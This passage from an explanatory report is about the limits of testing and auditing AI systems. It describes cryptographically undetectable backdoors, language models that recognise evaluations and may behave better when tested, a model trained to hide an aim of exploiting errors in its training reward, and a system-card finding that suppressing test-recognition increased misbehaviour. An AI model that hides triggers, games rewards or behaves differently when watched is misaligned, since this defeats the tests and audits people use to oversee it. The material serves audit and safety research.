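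Moss and colleagues applied this to a neural network that finds a runway in camera images. The inputs were the angle of approach and the distance to the runway, and a failure was an image in which the network missed the runway. They also compared the method with ordinary sampling on artificial problems with known answers. On one of these, 252,500 random samples produced no estimate of the failure probability, presumably because none failed. Even that result would support an upper limit of about 12 in a million.

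The new method estimates the probability of failure, where ordinary sampling gives only an upper limit, but the estimate depends on more assumptions. The tester has to know how likely each input is in operation. The model also has to predict correctly between the tested inputs, which is reasonable if nearby inputs usually have the same result. A combination lock breaks this assumption, because a code with one wrong digit gives the same result as any other wrong code. The runway detector had only two input variables and judged one image at a time, so testing it doesn't show how well the method would work with long action histories and a hidden memory.

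### Triggers hidden in learned systems

Random runs give useful limits on the failure rate because accidental failures come from the same disturbances that the simulator draws. This reasoning fails if someone has planted a trigger that ordinary inputs never contain and that they can supply later.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a model can contain a backdoor that no practical black-box test will find. A *backdoor* is a hidden change that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a secret signal. Their method adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. An attacker with the key can change the model's answer by slightly altering almost any input. Without the key, finding even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original is as hard as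 forging a signature.

A backdoor like this has far too many possible keys for a tester to try. A million clean tests still support the claim that fewer than three ordinary inputs in a million cause the failure, and that claim may well be true, but it doesn't cover inputs from an attacker who has the key. The result rests on standard cryptographic assumptions, and it shows that such backdoors can exist, not that anyone has put one in a particular system.

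A language model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently when tested, so the test can act as a trigger even if nobody designed or hid one. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell the difference in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. They scored each model by how often it would rank a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human group and 0.5 for guessing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the ability to tell tests from real use has become more common.

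A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave better during it. If it does, more tests of the same kind won't help, because they all share the feature that triggers the better behaviour. The upper limit of $3/N$ then applies only to behaviour in recognisable tests. The tester can make the tests more realistic, but can't easily confirm from the answers alone that the model no longer recognises them.

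### Do auditors need to see inside?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside auditors should be able to do more than send inputs to a model and read its replies. With access to the model's weights and internal activity, auditors can search more efficiently for inputs that cause harmful behavior, study how the model produces an answer, and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, code and the developer's own test results, which can show where to look for problems. They ask auditors to state what access they had, because finding no failure means less if the auditor could only send queries.

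Giving auditors inside access might leak weights and trade secrets, but Casper and colleagues argue that developers can reduce this risk with restricted interfaces, secure sites and legal agreements. The dispute over access matters most for audits that find no failure, because an auditor who has already reproduced a serious failure doesn't need inside access to prove it.

Even with full access, an auditor can't always tell whether a system has a hidden fault. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors, for certain simple kinds of network, that no efficient test can detect, even one that uses the weights and the training data. This limits what an auditor can promise, but it isn't a reason to refuse access, because many faults are much easier to find than a backdoor designed with cryptography.

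An experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), supports the case for more access. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to exploit errors in the systems that score models during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the aim. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found the aim. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not find it. Because only one team lacked the additional access, the result is suggestive at best, and it can't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference.

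Access to a model's internals can also help when the model recognises tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes how researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to recognising artificial scenarios, then repeated some of the safety tests. In some cases the model misbehaved more often. An auditor who could only read the model's replies could not have run this check and would have had only the first results, which showed less misbehaviour in those cases.
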